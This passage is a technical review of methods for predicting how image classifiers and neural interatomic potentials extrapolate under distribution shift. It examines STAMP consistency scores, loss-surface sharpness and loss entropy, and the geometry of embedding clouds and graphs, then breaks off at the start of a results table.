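For ImageNet models, Mahbub and Biswas first adjust each model's confidence by temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a number T before turning them into probabilities. They choose T to minimize loss on 2,000 held-out images. They then compare the scores of 27 models with their accuracy on five shifted datasets.

| Target set | Type of shift | Rank correlation | Partial correlation, controlling for ImageNet accuracy |
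|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Unusual viewpoints and backgrounds | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Dollar Street | Homes in different regions and income groups | 0.940 | 0.804 |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that models tend to misclassify | 0.928 | 0.755 |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 0.911 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet-C | Blur, noise and other artificial damage | 0.905 | 0.662 |

These partial correlations are much stronger evidence than the X-ray results are that STAMP adds predictive information beyond held-out accuracy. On Dollar Street, ImageNet accuracy alone had a rank correlation of 0.902 with target accuracy, which accounts for 81% of the variation in ranks. Adding STAMP raises this to 93%. The results don't depend on one unusual model, since the correlation on ObjectNet stayed between 0.982 and 0.988 when Mahbub and Biswas left out each model in turn. But 27 models is a small sample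 for a partial correlation. The 95% interval around the lowest value, 0.662, runs from about 0.37 to 0.84, and it would be wider if related models aren't fully independent evidence.

STAMP may add information mainly because it uses the full set of probabilities, while accuracy counts only right and wrong answers. Suppose a model chooses between two equally common classes, is always certain, and makes the same share of errors in each. Its score then depends only on its accuracy. With 90% accuracy, two images of one class get different answers 18% of the time and two images of different classes 82% of the time, so the score is 1 − 0.18/0.82 = 0.78. With 80% accuracy, it is 0.53. For real models, the score also reflects how confident they are in their right and wrong answers, but so does the held-out loss, which developers already compute. A partial correlation that controls for both accuracy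 and held-out loss would show whether comparing pairs of images adds information.

### Does STAMP add more under larger shifts?

Mahbub and Biswas contradict themselves about how the partial correlation changes with the size of the shift. In their theory section, they predict that it rises with larger shifts, because source accuracy then explains less of the target accuracy, and they cite the five ImageNet results in support. But in the caption of a figure with the same results, they write that the partial correlation falls steadily as the shift becomes more severe.

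The results support neither claim, because Mahbub and Biswas don't measure the size of any of the five shifts. The partial correlation is highest for ObjectNet and lowest for ImageNet-C, but either could be considered the more severe shift. ImageNet-C would allow a direct test, since it contains the same photographs at five levels of damage, but they average the accuracies over all five levels.

### What the error bound guarantees

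Mahbub and Biswas also derive an approximate upper limit on a model's target error:

4(1 − S)/S + 2Ld/γ.

Here d is the largest allowed distance between source and target, L is the most the outputs can change per unit change in the input, and γ is the average distance between the model's typical outputs for neighbouring classes.

The first term alone is too large to be useful. ResNet-18 scores 0.776, so its first term is 1.15, which would allow an error rate of 115%. The term is below 1 only if the score exceeds 0.8, and just three of the 44 X-ray models score that high. The best of them scores 0.805, which gives a limit of 97% before adding the second term. To guarantee an error rate below 10%, a model would need a score above 0.975 even with no shift.

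A second version of the bound replaces the first term with exp(−γ²/8), where γ now refers to a single class. Two sets of class probabilities that each add up to 1 are at most √2 apart, so this term can't fall below 78%, even for a perfect model. The derivation also requires probabilities that add up to 1, but the X-ray models give a separate probability for each of 14 diseases. The support for STAMP therefore comes from the observed correlations.

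Mahbub and Biswas also tested STAMP as an alarm for models whose AUC on VinDr-CXR would fall below a chosen limit. It raised no false alarms for limits up to 0.821. However, they used 35% of the models to calibrate the alarm, so an evaluator doing the same would need to know how some models perform on the target.

### Where STAMP fails

STAMP, which was calculated over all 14 diseases, did worst on RSNA, where the only task is to detect pneumonia. Calculating it from the pneumonia outputs alone raised the correlation from 0.311 to 0.663. However, Mahbub and Biswas compare this pneumonia-only score with a held-out AUC averaged over all the diseases, when they should use the held-out AUC for pneumonia alone. RSNA is also a different kind of test from the others, because it consists of NIH images that experts relabeled.

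The score ranked some models far from their true place on VinDr-CXR. Two image transformers, DeiT-Base and MViTv2-T, were each 20 places off among the 44 models. Mahbub and Biswas attribute this to very confident outputs, with probabilities above 0.97, which make it harder for the score to separate models. ResNet50-SE, which uses channel attention to strengthen some of its internal features and weaken others, was 21 places off. Its outputs changed unusually little between NIH X-rays of one patient, but this stability didn't carry over to the Vietnamese images.

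Mahbub and Biswas note that an evaluator could detect both problems without target data. But they found the problems by looking at which models STAMP had ranked wrongly, so they would need to set a rule for excluding such models and then test it on a new target set.

Concept shift is another failure case, because STAMP doesn't change when the target hospital defines a disease differently.

STAMP can also give a high score to a model that relies on a shortcut shared by both images in a pair. A model that detected only pacemakers would give similar outputs for every X-ray of one patient and different outputs for patients with and without a pacemaker, so its score would be close to 1. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a real shortcut in the NIH collection. Doctors treat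 a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had one. The model's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, so it did worse on the untreated patients, who are in more danger.

If a patient has a drain in both X-rays, a model that relies on the drain will give consistent outputs. An evaluator who suspects this could choose pairs taken before and after doctors inserted the drain. But the treatment also changes the lung, so it would be hard to tell whether the drain or the change in the lung had altered the model's answer.

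## Does the shape of the training loss around a model's weights predict extrapolation?

The shape of the training loss predicts extrapolation within some groups of similar models, but not reliably. In several large experiments, the models with the flattest loss tended to do worst on target data. STAMP uses only a model's outputs, but an evaluator who also has the weights can change them slightly and measure how much the training loss rises. The minimum is called flat if the loss rises slowly and sharp if it rises quickly. This measurement requires the labelled training set but no target data.

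### Why a flat minimum might help

Training moves the weights to a low point of the loss surface for the training data. If the loss surface for the target data is shifted sideways, the trained weights are no longer at its lowest point, and their loss is larger when the surface is steeper. Suppose a model has one weight w and a training loss of ½a(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and the target loss has the same curvature a but is lowest at w = 1.5. The trained model's target loss is then ½a × 0.5², which is 0.125 if a is 1 and 2 if a is 16.

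This argument assumes that the surface keeps its shape and moves sideways. If the surface only moves up, the loss rises by the same amount at a flat minimum as at a sharp one. Vita and Schwalbe-Koda checked this for a neural potential trained on the 300 K snapshots of 3BPA, by recomputing its loss surface on labelled snapshots from 600 K and 1,200 K. The energy-error surface moved both up and sideways, but the force-error surface only moved up. Forces move the atoms in a simulation, so the argument applies less directly to the quantity that matters most. Vita and Schwalbe-Koda suggest that the mismatch in energy may still do harm, because the potential calculates its forces from its energy.

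Other arguments for flat minima concern new data from the training distribution. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) summarises one based on simplicity. At a flat minimum, a few digits per weight are enough to keep the loss low, so the model has a short description. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) gives a related argument from PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average error of models sampled at random around the trained weights. At a flat minimum, the samples can spread further from those weights and still have a low loss, which tightens the bound.

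Flat directions can also be a bad sign, because a weight change that barely affects the training loss can still alter a prediction, as in the local ensembles of Madras and colleagues. A flat minimum allows many such changes. They are harmless only if they also leave predictions on the target data unchanged, and the training loss doesn't measure whether they do.

### Sharpness and random directions

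A common definition of sharpness is the largest rise in training loss L that any change ε of length at most ρ can cause:

max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

An evaluator can instead average the rise over random changes. This average can be much smaller than the largest rise. Suppose a model has 100 weights, and its loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0 in the other 99. With ρ = 0.1, the largest rise is ½ × 0.1² × 100 = 0.5. Curvature averages 1 over random directions, so the average rise is 0.005.

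Vita and Schwalbe-Koda use random directions. They pick a direction δ, move the weights along it in steps, and compute the training loss at each step. A step of a given length has a large effect on a network with small weights and a small effect on one with large weights, so they apply filter normalisation. A filter is a group of weights that together compute one feature. For each filter i with weights θᵢ, they rescale the random direction to

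δ̄ᵢ = δᵢ · ‖θᵢ‖/‖δᵢ‖.

A step of 0.1 then changes every filter by 10% of its length.

### Where held-out error stops being useful

Vita and Schwalbe-Koda began with the published errors of several potentials on 3BPA. For each potential, they fitted a line through the force errors at 300, 600 and 1,200 K and used its slope to measure how badly the potential extrapolates. Among potentials trained only on the 300 K snapshots, the slope roughly followed the logarithm of the 300 K error, despite large differences in design. The exceptions were the two pretrained ANI models, which extrapolated better than the trend predicts.

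They then trained many versions of MACE and of NequIP, another neural potential. Among the most accurate versions, the 300 K error no longer separated good extrapolators from bad ones. For example, two five-layer NequIP models had force errors of 14.4 and 14.5 meV/Å at 300 K, but 85.2 and 101.3 meV/Å at 1,200 K. In simulations at 1,600 K, the first model lasted 3.62 picoseconds on average before failing, and the second lasted 2.27.

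Memorised label errors probably don't cause such differences. When Vita and Schwalbe-Koda added random noise to the training forces, the potentials did not fit the noise, and their error on the original forces was substantially smaller than the noise.

### How loss entropy works

To compare such models, Vita and Schwalbe-Koda propose a measure called loss entropy. It works as follows:

1. Draw 20 random directions at right angles to each other and apply filter normalisation.
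2. Compute the training loss at a series of steps t along each direction.
3. At each step, average the loss over the 20 directions to get a single curve, ℓ̄(t).
4. Add up the contributions of all the steps:

S(T) = k log[Σₜ exp(−ℓ̄(t)/kT)].

The formula comes from physics, where entropy reflects how many states a system can reach at a temperature T. Here k is set to 1, and T sets how large a loss still counts as low. Steps with a loss far above T add almost nothing.

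With five steps and kT = 1, losses of 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 give a sum of exp(−loss/kT) of 2.95 and an S of 1.08. If the losses are four times as large, the sum falls to 1.31 and S to 0.27. A flat curve with zero loss would give S = log 5 = 1.61.

Loss entropy also depends on how well the model fits the training data. Adding 0.5 to every loss in the flatter example leaves the shape of the curve unchanged but lowers S from 1.08 to 0.58. A model can therefore have a higher S just because its training error is lower, which may already be apparent from held-out error.

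A potential has separate errors for energy and force, so Vita and Schwalbe-Koda compute an entropy for each and combine them:

S = 0.2 · S_E + 0.8 · S_F.

The temperatures are 4 meV per atom for energy and 40 meV/Å for force. One five-layer NequIP model has an energy entropy of 2.14 and a force entropy of 2.31, which combine to a score of 2.28. Moderate changes to the temperatures had little effect on the models' ranking.

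### Simulations at 1,600 K

The 30 simulations run with each model started from the molecule's lowest-energy shape. A simulation failed when two bonded atoms moved more than 2 Å apart. The molecule took about 2 picoseconds to heat up, so simulations with the least stable models failed before it had settled at 1,600 K. Only 36 of the 390 NequIP simulations lasted the full 6 picoseconds.

Loss entropy did best at comparing NequIP models with different numbers of layers.

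| Layers | Force error at 300 K (meV/Å) | Loss entropy | Mean time to failure (ps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.2 | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 2.02 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 2.28 | 4.62 |

The entropy ranks all four models correctly, whereas the 300 K error ranks the four-layer model above the five-layer one. The entropy gets this pair right because of its energy term. Going from four to five layers raised the energy entropy from 0.19 to 2.14 but lowered the force entropy from 2.48 to 2.31.

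The results for different optimisers were mixed. Among five-layer models, the entropy correctly ranked a baseline, one trained with AMSGrad (a variant of the Adam optimiser) and one that used a running average of its weights. Among two-layer models, the baseline had a higher entropy than the AMSGrad model (1.61 against 1.50) but failed slightly sooner (2.04 against 2.24 picoseconds).

Averaging MACE's weights from late in training and changing the balance between the energy and force losses together raised the entropy from 2.02 to 2.16. The model also became more stable, with the time to failure rising from 2.25 to 2.68 picoseconds, while its error at 300 K hardly changed.

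Loss entropy failed to predict extrapolation when Vita and Schwalbe-Koda varied the symmetry order of MACE, which determines how much directional information its features carry. The order-1 model had the highest entropy of all the MACE models, 2.42, but lasted only 0.89 picoseconds, while the order-2 model had an entropy of 2.06 and lasted 3.42 picoseconds. Vita and Schwalbe-Koda suspect that filter normalisation is the cause, because the symmetry order changes the number of weights in some filters, so steps of the same normalised length may not be comparable. An evaluator comparing models with different designs could have the same problem.

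### Did loss entropy improve on held-out error?

The published results are enough to calculate how well different measures rank the models by mean time to failure. In the table, a positive rank correlation means models with lower error or higher entropy tended to last longer. The 1,200 K error comes from a real OOD test and requires target labels.

| Models | Force error at 300 K | Loss entropy | Force error at 1,200 K |
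|---|---|---|---|
| 10 NequIP models | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| The 6 most accurate of them at 300 K | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 10 MACE models | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| The 7 most accurate of them at 300 K | −0.27 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

For both designs, the ordinary 300 K error ranked all ten models better than loss entropy did. Among the NequIP models, the partial correlation between loss entropy and stability, controlling for that error, is 0.37, but with only ten models the 95% interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.83.

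Vita and Schwalbe-Koda proposed using the entropy to separate models that are already accurate. It separated the MACE models better than the 300 K error did, but the NequIP models worse. Neither result is strong evidence with only six or seven models.

The stability measurements are also noisy. Two NequIP models with identical listed settings lasted 2.84 and 1.96 picoseconds on average, and two such MACE models lasted 2.53 and 1.72. These gaps are about 3.5 and 2.7 standard errors, too large to come from running only 30 simulations per model, so the trained copies probably differ. In each pair, the copy with the higher entropy lasted longer, which is encouraging but could be chance. Many of the differences between optimisers are smaller than these gaps, so a fair test would need several copies of each model.

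Vita and Schwalbe-Koda also trained the models on 25, 125, 250 and 500 snapshots and measured how quickly the error fell as the training set grew. The entropy correlated with this rate too, though less clearly for MACE.

Loss entropy needs no DFT calculations, but it takes a lot of computation. Computing each loss on the curve requires a full pass through the training data, which is about as much work as one round of training. Using 20 directions with, say, 25 steps along each would require 500 passes. Vita and Schwalbe-Koda say the total computation can be comparable to that of training the model. This is practical for 500 snapshots of one molecule, but for a dataset the size of OMol25 an evaluator would have to use a small sample.

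Later work on materials by Dale and colleagues compares the loss surface on in-distribution data with the surface on OOD data, and suggests that sudden jumps in the loss may indicate where a model fails to generalise. A related poster by Dale, Li and colleagues, *Probing Feature Representations in ML Models for Materials Discovery Through Loss*, describes graph networks trained without materials that contain iron or oxygen. Those that predict enthalpy typically generalised to missing elements unless the training set lacked oxides, while those that predict band gaps did poorly on whichever of the two elements was missing. Comparing loss surfaces requires labelled OOD materials, so it can help explain a failure but can't predict one from training data alone.

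### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues showed that a developer can make a network look as sharp as they like without changing any of its predictions. Suppose a model with weights u and v predicts uvx for an input x, and is trained only on x = 1 with label 1. The loss is ½(uv − 1)², which is zero whenever uv = 1, and the curvatures for the two weights then add up to u² + v². With u = v = 1 the total is 2, and with u = 10 and v = 0.1 it is 100.01. Both versions give the same answer to every input, so they extrapolate identically, but the second appears about 50 times as sharp.

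Researchers responded by measuring changes relative to the size of the weights. In the example, raising either weight by 10% raises uv by 10% in both versions. Adaptive sharpness is based on this idea. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that this kind of rescaling doesn't affect adaptive sharpness in the main types of image network. Filter normalisation similarly protects loss entropy against the rescaling of whole filters.

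Even by relative measures, a classifier can look flat just because it is confident. For two classes and the usual logistic loss, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's raw output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives the correct class. This is 0.09 at 90% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore get flatter by scaling up its outputs, without changing any of its answers. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) finds that a network can fit all the training data and be arbitrarily flat, yet fail to generalise. Flatness together with low confidence does give a guarantee, which is tighter where the network is less confident. To address the problem, Andriushchenko and colleagues also measure sharpness after rescaling each network's outputs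 to a common spread.

Sharpness also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* explains that when every step uses the whole training set, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. That would be about 200 for a rate of 0.01 and 2,000 for a rate of 0.001. A difference in sharpness between two models may therefore mostly reflect their learning rates, which the developer already knows.

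### Sharper models that do better on target data

The early evidence for flatness came mainly from small image datasets. According to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), sharpness-based measures had the highest correlation with generalisation in a large study by Jiang and colleagues. The Jiang study did not include distribution shift.

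Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger models and on shifted data. They compared sharpness with test error using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that the two rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A positive correlation would mean that flatter models tend to do better.

"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" tested whether models do worse when their training loss rises more sharply around the weights. In 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, depending on how sharpness was measured. This held on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on three shifted sets. In 72 versions of CLIP, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, the flatter models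 consistently did worse on the shifted sets.

The learning rate probably explains the CLIP result. A high learning rate during fine-tuning tends to produce a flatter minimum, but it also changes more of the features CLIP learned from a much larger dataset, which are more robust to shifts. On this explanation, a flatter minimum was a sign that fine-tuning had damaged those features.

Another experiment used 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds and had nearly the same held-out accuracy, but their error rates on one shifted test set ranged from about 45% to 95%. Sharpness did not predict these differences, and its correlation with error never exceeded 0.04.

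To check whether the large models were the problem, Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same image alterations, flatter ones clearly did better on ordinary test images. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure. For the transformers, one version gave −0.68. The pattern was even less clear on blurred and otherwise damaged photographs.

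A simple model shows why no single measure of sharpness can always work. The model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. With suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness is the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, and its worst-case sharpness is the size of the largest one. With coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), both values are 1. With (½, ½, ½, ½), the average-case value is 2 and the worst-case value is ½. The first model is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The average-case measure is a good guide if the true rule depends on only a few inputs, and the worst-case measure is better if the rule depends on many.

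A minimum can also be sharp because the task requires fine distinctions. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained small networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. When some of the labels were randomised, the networks memorised them, reached sharper minima and generally did worse on test data. Moving the circles closer together also led to sharper minima, but the networks still classified every test point correctly. An evaluator can't tell from sharpness alone whether a network has memorised errors or learned a difficult but correct boundary.

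They then trained larger image networks from matched starting weights, with and without common techniques against overfitting, such as altering the training images. These techniques often produced sharper minima, even by measures that rescaling doesn't affect, and better accuracy on ordinary and damaged photographs. Among networks trained without the techniques, however, flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test performance. Pooling networks from different training methods can therefore reverse a relation that holds within one method, as it did with the convolutional networks of Andriushchenko and colleagues.

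Training on more data can also make a good model look sharp. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that models trained on large datasets lie in sharp minima of the loss on a smaller dataset, yet generalise better than models at the flat minima found for that same loss. Someone who measures flatness on 500 snapshots might therefore reject a potential that was trained on far more data.

Combining sharpness with another measure may work better. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested 16 pairs, each combining a measure of sharpness with a measure of model complexity. Well-chosen pairs explained generalisation well in a range of settings, but the results depended heavily on how far the researchers moved the weights when measuring sharpness. Some failures remained, and it is unclear whether better measurements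 or additional factors would remove them.

### Error bounds based on sharpness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, try to give flatness a theoretical basis. They divide all possible examples into K regions and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ training loss + M·d + 2ε + 3M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ))/n).

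M is the largest possible loss, and n is the number of training examples. The distance d is the sum, over all regions, of the difference between the share of source examples and the share of target examples in that region. ε is the most the loss can differ between examples in the same region. For a simple network with one hidden layer, and under further assumptions, lower sharpness provably gives a smaller upper bound on ε.

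Flatness therefore helps only with shifts that stay within a region. If the target examples fall into different regions, d is large however flat the minimum is, and estimating d requires target data. The bound is also very loose. One of their simulations uses K = 1,000 and n = 500, which with δ = 0.05 makes the last term alone 5M, five times the largest possible loss. It is still tighter than an earlier bound that grows with the size of the model.

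Their small experiments suggest that flatness predicts better extrapolation. In one, they trained networks on handwritten digits rotated by various angles and tested them on an angle missing from the training data. Networks with a flatter loss around their weights did better, but the comparison doesn't control for held-out accuracy.

In another experiment, they fitted a linear model with a penalty on large weights, then gradually rotated the true rule away from the one in the training data. A stronger penalty gave a flatter minimum and a lower loss after the rotation. But the penalty also shrinks the predictions towards zero. Once the rotation has reversed the sign of the correct answers, smaller predictions are closer to the truth whatever the shape of the loss, so the result is only weak evidence that flatness itself improves extrapolation.

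### Training for flatness

Developers can also use flatness as a goal during training, which is different from using it to test a finished model. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by taking each training step in two stages. It first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

w′ = w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖.

It then calculates the gradient at w′ but applies the update to the original weights:

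w_new = w − η∇L(w′).

This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each step needs two gradient calculations instead of one.

*Allegro-Legato* (Ibayashi, Razakh et al., 2023) used SAM to train Allegro, a neural potential, on liquid ammonia. Compared with ordinary training, simulations of 432 atoms ran more than twice as long before failing when ρ was 0.005, but failed slightly sooner when ρ was 0.05. The benefit was larger in bigger systems. By the paper's fitted curves, a thousandfold increase in the number of atoms shortens the time to failure by a factor of 7.4 with ordinary training and 2.6 with SAM.

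The SAM version had a force error on held-out data of 15.9 meV/Å, compared with 14.7 for the ordinary version, so an evaluator using held-out error would have chosen the ordinary version, which was less stable. Choosing the model with lower sharpness would have led to the SAM version, which had a sharpness of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the ordinary one. Ibayashi and colleagues also found that more detailed versions of Allegro were less sharp and more stable than the simplest one. But they measured the sharpness of only four models, and some of these also differed in size.

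Averaging the weights from many points in training is another way to reach flatter minima, and it was part of the change that made MACE more stable. SWAD (Cha et al., 2021) uses such averages to improve accuracy on unseen domains. SAM optimizes for flatness more directly, but in later tests on unseen domains it did no better than SWAD, and adding it to SWAD lowered accuracy. If flatness explained SWAD's success, we would expect SAM to help too.

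SAM's success is also not evidence that flatter models extrapolate better in general, because SAM may help for reasons other than flatness. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that image networks trained with SAM often ended in sharper minima than ordinary networks, by measures that rescaling doesn't affect, and still performed better. Developers can use SAM because it improves results, but a test of finished models has to rank them correctly however they were trained.

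Training with SAM still requires choosing ρ. Ibayashi and colleagues tried six values and kept the one whose simulations lasted longest. Chemists can do this without new labels because a broken simulation is easy to recognise. A hospital has no such sign that an X-ray classifier has failed, so it would have to choose ρ by held-out accuracy or by an artificial shift such as altered images.

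## Do a model's internal representations and circuits reveal fragility?

Internal measurements reveal some weaknesses that held-out accuracy misses, but their usefulness depends on the type of shift and the source data available. The shape of a network's embeddings can help predict how well it will adapt to new classes. The circuits that drive models' answers can help rank those models if the source data come from several domains. Researchers have also built graphs from embeddings, but the main evidence for them comes from checkpoints of a single training run, where taking the last checkpoint works about as well.

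An image classifier turns an image into an embedding, often a list of several hundred numbers or more, and its last layer uses those numbers to pick a class. Two networks with the same held-out accuracy can discard different details before the last layer, and the difference may matter only after the data distribution shifts.

### Class point clouds

A network's embeddings of the images in one class form a cloud of points. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the shape of these clouds on source data to predict how useful the embeddings will be for classes the network has never seen.

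A simple measure of shape is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a cloud fills. If λᵢ is the variance of the cloud along its i-th principal component, the ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

A cloud with a variance of 1 in each of four directions has a participation ratio of 4. With variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio falls to 1.7, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

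The participation ratio doesn't take into account which directions help to tell the classes apart. Chou and colleagues therefore prefer measures based on how easily the clouds can be separated. Suppose we project the clouds onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the clouds at least half the time, so it is low for clouds that are easy to separate. For P clouds,

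N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)).

D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the clouds vary. R is the effective radius, a cloud's spread relative to the length of the vector to its centre. Ψ is the utility, which lies between 0 and 1 and is low when a network has compressed its clouds without making them much easier to separate. All three measures give more weight to the points that matter most for the boundary between classes.

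For two clouds with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N_crit is 20/(0.9 × 2) = 11.1. Halving D to 5 halves N_crit to 5.6. A low effective dimension therefore makes the training classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that networks with a higher D did better on new classes. They suggest that a low D and a low Ψ are signs of overspecialisation. A network may need only a few features to separate its training classes, such as grass in the background of photographs of cows, and a new task may depend on features it did not use.

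### Similar accuracy, different results on new classes

Chou and colleagues trained nine network designs on CIFAR-10, including ResNets, VGG networks and a DenseNet. For each design they tried two optimisers, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks had more than 99% accuracy on the training set and 88% to 95% on held-out images.

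To test a network on new classes, they froze it and trained a new linear layer, called a linear probe, on its embeddings of labelled images from another dataset. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 different classes, and ImageNet, with its photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-100's. They measured OOD performance by the probe's accuracy on further images from the dataset it was trained on.

Held-out accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the probe's accuracy. The participation ratio, effective dimension and utility correlated strongly with the probe's accuracy across designs, model sizes and optimisers. The numerical rank, which counts the directions with at least a thousandth of the largest variance, did well in most settings but failed in a few. The three stronger measures worked about as well on the training images as on held-out ones, so an evaluator could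 compute them from the training set alone.

A high effective dimension isn't always a good sign. Untrained networks also have a very high effective dimension, but their embeddings are poor. The measure is therefore suitable only for comparing trained networks with similar accuracy.

The relation also disappeared when Chou and colleagues tested the same kind of networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with noise, fog and other artificial damage. These images belong to the original ten classes, so the test needs no probe. Held-out accuracy was the best predictor on this test, although it didn't always work.

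### Two versions of the same ImageNet network

Developers often download a pretrained network instead of training one. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, offers two sets of weights for some designs, and the newer set is usually more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues compared the two versions of 20 designs, using linear probes on nine datasets that included flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. Their rule predicts that one version will do better if both its effective dimension and its utility are higher by more than the measurement error. Otherwise it makes no prediction.

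The table shows five of the designs, with the older version first in each pair.

| Design | Effective dimension | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Aircraft accuracy (%) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetX-1.6GF | 11.35 / 9.19 | 77.0 / 79.7 | 40.4 / 23.0 | 8 of 9 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.48 / 9.14 | 78.3 / 82.3 | 35.5 / 23.2 | 7 of 9 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 9.19 / 10.59 | 78.5 / 81.6 | 27.6 / 28.0 | 8 of 9 |
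| ViT-L/16 | 9.56 / 6.49 | 85.2 / 88.1 | 45.5 / 55.8 | 4 of 9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9.89 / 8.32 | 85.7 / 88.6 | 46.9 / 55.2 | 1 of 9 |

For the two vision transformers (ViT), "older" means that only the last layer was trained on ImageNet, and "newer" means that the whole network was.

The published results include 126 predictions for 14 designs, of which 92 (73%) were correct. Chou and colleagues compare this with 37% for choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy, but that figure appears to cover all 20 designs. On the same 14 designs, that method would have been right about a third of the time.

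Always choosing the older version is a harder baseline to beat, and would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases (67%). The rule got seven more right, all because it chose the newer version of Wide ResNet-50, the only design for which it did so. An evaluator wouldn't have known in advance to prefer older versions, whereas the clouds gave a reason to. However, eight of the 14 designs are RegNets, so the 126 predictions provide much less evidence than 126 independent ones would.

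The size of the difference in effective dimension was also a poor guide to how reliable a prediction was. The difference was largest for ViT-L/16, where the rule was right on only four datasets. Rules based on other measures of the clouds, alone or in pairs, were right 62% to 76% of the time, and some did slightly better than the main rule. The results therefore support the shape of the clouds as a useful signal more than they support these two measures.

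These predictions concern frozen networks. When Chou and colleagues retrained all the weights on flowers or cars, the two versions reached similar accuracy, although the older one sometimes learned faster at first. A developer with enough labels to train a probe could also compare both versions directly. The measure is most useful when a developer must choose a network before knowing the new task.

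### Graphs of neighbouring embeddings

A class cloud can also be described by which of its points are neighbours. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, turn each cloud into a graph in three steps:

1. Take a sample of source images from one class and scale every embedding to length 1.
2. Link two images if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours, for example with k = 10.
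3. Give the link between images i and j the weight exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/(σᵢσⱼ)), where z is an embedding and σ is the distance from an image to its k-th neighbour.

Their method, TorRicc, computes two numbers from the graph. The first is a spectral term that measures the complexity of the whole graph. If W is the matrix of link weights and G is a diagonal matrix with the total weight of each image's links, the normalised Laplacian is

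L = I − G^(−1/2) W G^(−1/2).

The spectral term is the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian. For a connected graph, it depends on the number of ways to connect all the images without forming a loop, corrected for how many links each image has. If three images are linked in a chain with weights of 1, there is one way to connect them, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2, and the term is log 2 = 0.69. Adding the third link makes a triangle, which has three ways to connect the images. The eigenvalues become 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and the term rises to log 2.25 = 0.81.

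Some of the published values, such as 1,002, are far too large for this formula. Hazratian and Zia probably calculated them with an unnormalised Laplacian, which also depends on the total weight of the links.

The second number is the average Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which measures how much the neighbourhoods of linked images overlap. For a link between u and v,

κ(u, v) = 1 − W₁(μ_u, μ_v)/d(u, v).

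Here d is the distance between u and v along the graph, μ_u spreads a probability of 1 over the neighbours of u, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between μ_u and μ_v. In the triangle, half of the probability has to move one step, so the curvature is 0.5. If a link is the only bridge between two groups, and each end has two other neighbours, its curvature is −0.67.

Hazratian and Zia expect robust networks to have a low spectral term and high curvature. They argue that a small change to an image should leave it among the same neighbours, well inside its own class. They standardise both numbers across the checkpoints of one run and subtract the curvature from the spectral term to get the GeoScore, where lower is better.

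### Do the graphs measure more than training progress?

Hazratian and Zia trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested its checkpoints on CIFAR-10.1, a new collection of similar photographs. They compared their two measures with several others.

| Measure on source data | Rank correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
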